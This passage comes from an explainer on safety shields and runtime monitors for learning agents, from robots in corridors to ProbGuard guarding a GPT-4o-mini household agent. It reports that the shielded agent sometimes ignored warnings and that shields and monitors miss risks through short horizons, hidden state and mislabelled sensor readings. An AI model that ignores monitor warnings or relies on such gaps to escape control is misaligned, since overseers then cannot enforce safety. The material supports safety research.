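The program builds only states close to the actual run, so the method also works in huge or changing worlds. However, the δ rule's guarantee covers only h steps and does not limit the risk of the whole run. Computing time has no limit either, so the agent must be able to wait if the program has not finished. The small model can become too large if the horizon is long or contains many decisions, or if there are many other vehicles.

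Because the program starts early, it averages over the positions that other vehicles might reach. For example, a vehicle might have a 0.1 probability of blocking the left way by the time the robot arrives, which would make a collision there certain, while the right way always has a collision risk of 0.15. The left way is safer on average, so at δ = 1 the shield allows only the left way, even if the vehicle is blocking it when the robot arrives. The remedy that Könighofer and colleagues describe is to recompute the shield whenever another vehicle makes a choice, if enough time remains.

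A shield can force an agent into a danger that lies beyond the shield's horizon. Suppose a one-way passage leads from corridor2 to the office in two stretches of six steps, with a decision point between them. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, so the designer picks seven steps. A robot that enters the passage unwashed is certain to break the rule after 12 steps, but its risk within seven steps is 0. The long way has a risk of 0.02, compared with 0 for the passage, so the shield blocks the long way at any δ above 0 and forces the robot into the passage.

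Model predictive shielding guards against this by accepting an action only if the backup policy can reach, within k steps, a state from which it can stay safe forever, and the passage contains no such state.

Könighofer and colleagues tested their shield on a two-player version of the game SNAKE, using a deep Q-learning agent. The shield improved performance during learning in every setting. In most experiments, however, once the shield was removed, policies trained with it behaved less safely than policies trained without one, even when the learner had received penalties for blocked actions. The researchers conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

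### Continuous states

A robot's position in a corridor is continuous, so there are infinitely many states. The designer can divide the corridor into cells and treat each cell as a state. For each cell and action, the designer takes a set of distributions that includes the transition distribution from every point in the cell. The cells then form a robust MDP like the one for learned probabilities, and a function β that passes the test on this MDP bounds the risk at every point. All points in a cell must have the same label, so a cell that straddles the office doorway has to count as office.

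The larger the cells, the more the method can overestimate risk. Let the drift probability of the short way in corridor1 be 0.08 + 0.04x, where x is the robot's position in metres from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5 it is 0.1, and the true risk of going short then long is 0.118. With 10 cm cells, the robot's cell runs from 0.5 to 0.6, and the worst drift probability in it is 0.104. The bound is then 0.104 + 0.896 × 0.02 ≈ 0.1219, so at ν = 0.12 the shield no longer lets the robot always go short. With 5 cm cells, the bound is 0.102 + 0.898 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11996, so the shield still lets the robot always go short.

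A designer can instead use one representative point per cell and bound the error. If the distribution over next cells differs by at most η in total variation between any point and its representative, the minimum risk over h steps computed from the representatives is within hη of the true value. In the example, η is at most 0.002 for cells of 5 cm, so the error over four steps is at most 0.008. The bound grows with h, so it is useless for endless runs, whereas the worst-case calculation needs no step limit.

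The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state, and this affects both calculations. With 20 intervals for each quantity, a robot described by its position and heading in a plane (three quantities) needs 8,000 cells. Six quantities need 64 million, and the twelve that describe a drone's position, attitude and velocities need about 4 × 10¹⁵.

*Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) uses a barrier function instead of cells. The designer supplies this function, which is non-negative exactly in the safe region, and a filter corrects the agent's control signals so that the function never becomes negative. The robot's motion follows a known equation plus an unknown disturbance. The program estimates the disturbance with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to data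 and gives a margin of error at each point. The safety guarantee holds with the confidence level of these margins.

The method replaces the table of risks with a function that someone has to find, and its safety rule has the simple form "always stay in this region". To enforce the sample rule, a designer would need a barrier around the office that applies only while the automaton is in *carrying*. The disturbance is deterministic, so the method does not use a threshold on the probability of a breach.

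When an agent observes images, nobody can write down the states, so Goodall and Belardinelli replace the calculation with simulated runs in a learned model. The version they tested has no useful bound for a whole game.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The robot may also be unable to tell which state it is in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues use a shield that tracks all the states that fit the observations so far. After each action, the shield finds every state the action could have led to from any state in the old set, and keeps those that fit the new observation.

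An action can be safe in each of these states separately and still be unsafe when the agent does not know which one it is in. Suppose a robot does not know whether it is in the east or the west wing of a building. A passage leads to a fork, where the left branch ends in a forbidden office in the east wing and the right branch does so in the west wing. Walking to the fork is safe in either wing if the robot knows which one it is in. If it does not know and cannot turn back, it is trapped, because neither branch is safe in both wings. The shield therefore allows an action only if every set of possible states that could result is winning, meaning that a single policy based on observations avoids a breach with certainty from all states in the set.

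Carr and colleagues use a theorem that whether a set of states is winning does not depend on how likely each state is. The designer therefore needs only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities. If the rule covers only what to avoid, the graph may include transitions that cannot happen, but it must include every one that can. The paper's formula for this condition is correct, but the sentence that introduces the theorem reverses it. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the graph must be exact.

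The theorem applies only when the allowed risk is zero. Suppose the washroom tap sometimes fails and the robot cannot feel it. After a wash, the set of possible states contains both (wash2, *clean*) and (wash2, *carrying*), so the shield bars the robot from the office, even if the tap fails only once in a million times. If the robot can inspect its hands, the set shrinks to one state and the shield may allow the office again. Allowing some risk would require tracking the probability of each state, and there are infinitely many such distributions. Koenighofer and colleagues note in their survey that computing policies for partly observed models is hard or even undecidable. Even the zero-risk problem is EXPTIME-complete, so its worst cases take exponential time. The two-trip world has only 21 product states but over two million non-empty sets of states.

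Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds, 4 to 7 cells on a side, in which a robot has to avoid moving opponents, save fuel or collect rocks. Computing each shield took a few minutes. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks, for an agent that trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually.

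| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also helped the agent learn. In one task, a robot that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, and reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. In a task where the shield rarely intervened, it barely changed the reward. Giving an unshielded agent the set of possible states as an extra input helped it learn but did not keep it safe.

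Gradually removing the shield worked well, whereas policies trained under a shield in the SNAKE experiments did badly without it. This may be because an agent experiences some of the consequences of unsafe actions itself while the shield is being removed. The two studies also used different games and learning algorithms, so the reason remains open.

### When a label is wrong

In the partly observed case, the designer knows what the robot cannot see. If a sensor gives a wrong label and nobody has modelled the error, the automaton reads a trace that doesn't match what happened. Cai and Vasile state their assumption that the program observes the true state and label at every step, and most other methods assume this without stating it. Koenighofer and colleagues warn in their survey that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies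 an object correctly.

Take the two-trip robot at ν = 0.12, with a sensor that reports a wash whenever the robot stands at the basin. The tap fails 5% of the time. The robot goes short on the first trip and long on the second, which the shield allows at a risk of 0.118. A failed first wash does no harm, because the robot goes straight to lab2 and handles a new sample anyway. After a failed second wash it walks into the office unwashed, while the automaton is in *clean*. The probability of reaching the second wash is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, so the true risk is

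0.118 + 0.882 × 0.05 ≈ 0.162.

The proof remains correct, but it concerns the recorded trace, which still breaks the rule with probability 0.118.

The effect depends on the direction of the error. If the sensor misses a wash, the robot stays away from the office unnecessarily and loses only reward. Missing a sample is as dangerous as reporting a wash that did not happen. If the sensor misses the office, the breach goes unrecorded. A sensor that overlooks half of all office visits would make the risk for a robot that goes long twice appear to be 0.0198 instead of 0.0396, and engineers who count breaches in test runs would underestimate the risk in the same way.

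In all these cases, if the recorded trace differs from the true one in at most a fraction λ of runs, the true risk is at most ν + λ, because a breach goes unrecorded only if a label is wrong. Even a low error rate can require a much stricter threshold. A camera system that mislabels each step independently with probability 0.001 makes at least one error in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% of 100-step runs. To guarantee a true risk of at most 0.12 with this bound, the designer would have to set the threshold to about 0.025, which is below the two-trip robot's minimum risk. Most label errors are harmless, so the true risk may be much lower, but showing this requires a model of the sensor.

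### Language-model agents and physical machines

An agent driven by a language model has no natural list of states, so ProbGuard describes its situation by a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. ProbGuard records runs of the agent, counts how often each combination of predicate values follows another, and builds a Markov chain from these frequencies. At run time it looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from the current combination, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

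The chain describes the agent's own behaviour, so the risk is V_π rather than V_min. At θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the estimated V_π exceeds 0.1. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the model's prompt, but the agent may ignore the warning. In the household tests, the agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
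| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Warning in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents most unsafe runs, but most of the work doesn't get done. Warning the agent instead preserves four fifths of the completed tasks, but 14% of runs are still unsafe, even though the monitor intervenes at an estimated risk of 10%. After a warning, the agent may behave differently from the agent in the recordings, so the chain may no longer describe it.

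With up to 32 combinations of predicates, a lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds, but the data are limited. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs for each household task. By their analysis, certifying a computed probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, so a transition that never occurred in 30 visits to a state with three possible successors gets a probability of 1/33, or about 0.03. Its true probability could be as high as 0.095 at 95% confidence.

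Certification would also be incomplete, as Wang and Wei point out, because it bounds estimation error but not the error caused by poorly chosen predicates. In their stove example, the predicate for time changes only when the limit is reached, so a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state and get the same predicted risk. A countdown like the one for traffic rules would distinguish them.

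ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules, in a simulator. It warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, though three of the seven came less than one second ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate on the safe runs was 100%. A monitor that always raises an alarm would also warn early, so only the results at θ = 0.3 are evidence in its favour.

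There is little evidence from physical machines. Recovery RL ran on a real surgical robot, but without a formal guarantee. The survey by Koenighofer and colleagues describes recent applications of shielding in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps. ProbShield, robust shielding and the shields of Heck and colleagues have proven limits on the risk of a whole run, but the papers that introduced them tested them only on models and in simulators.
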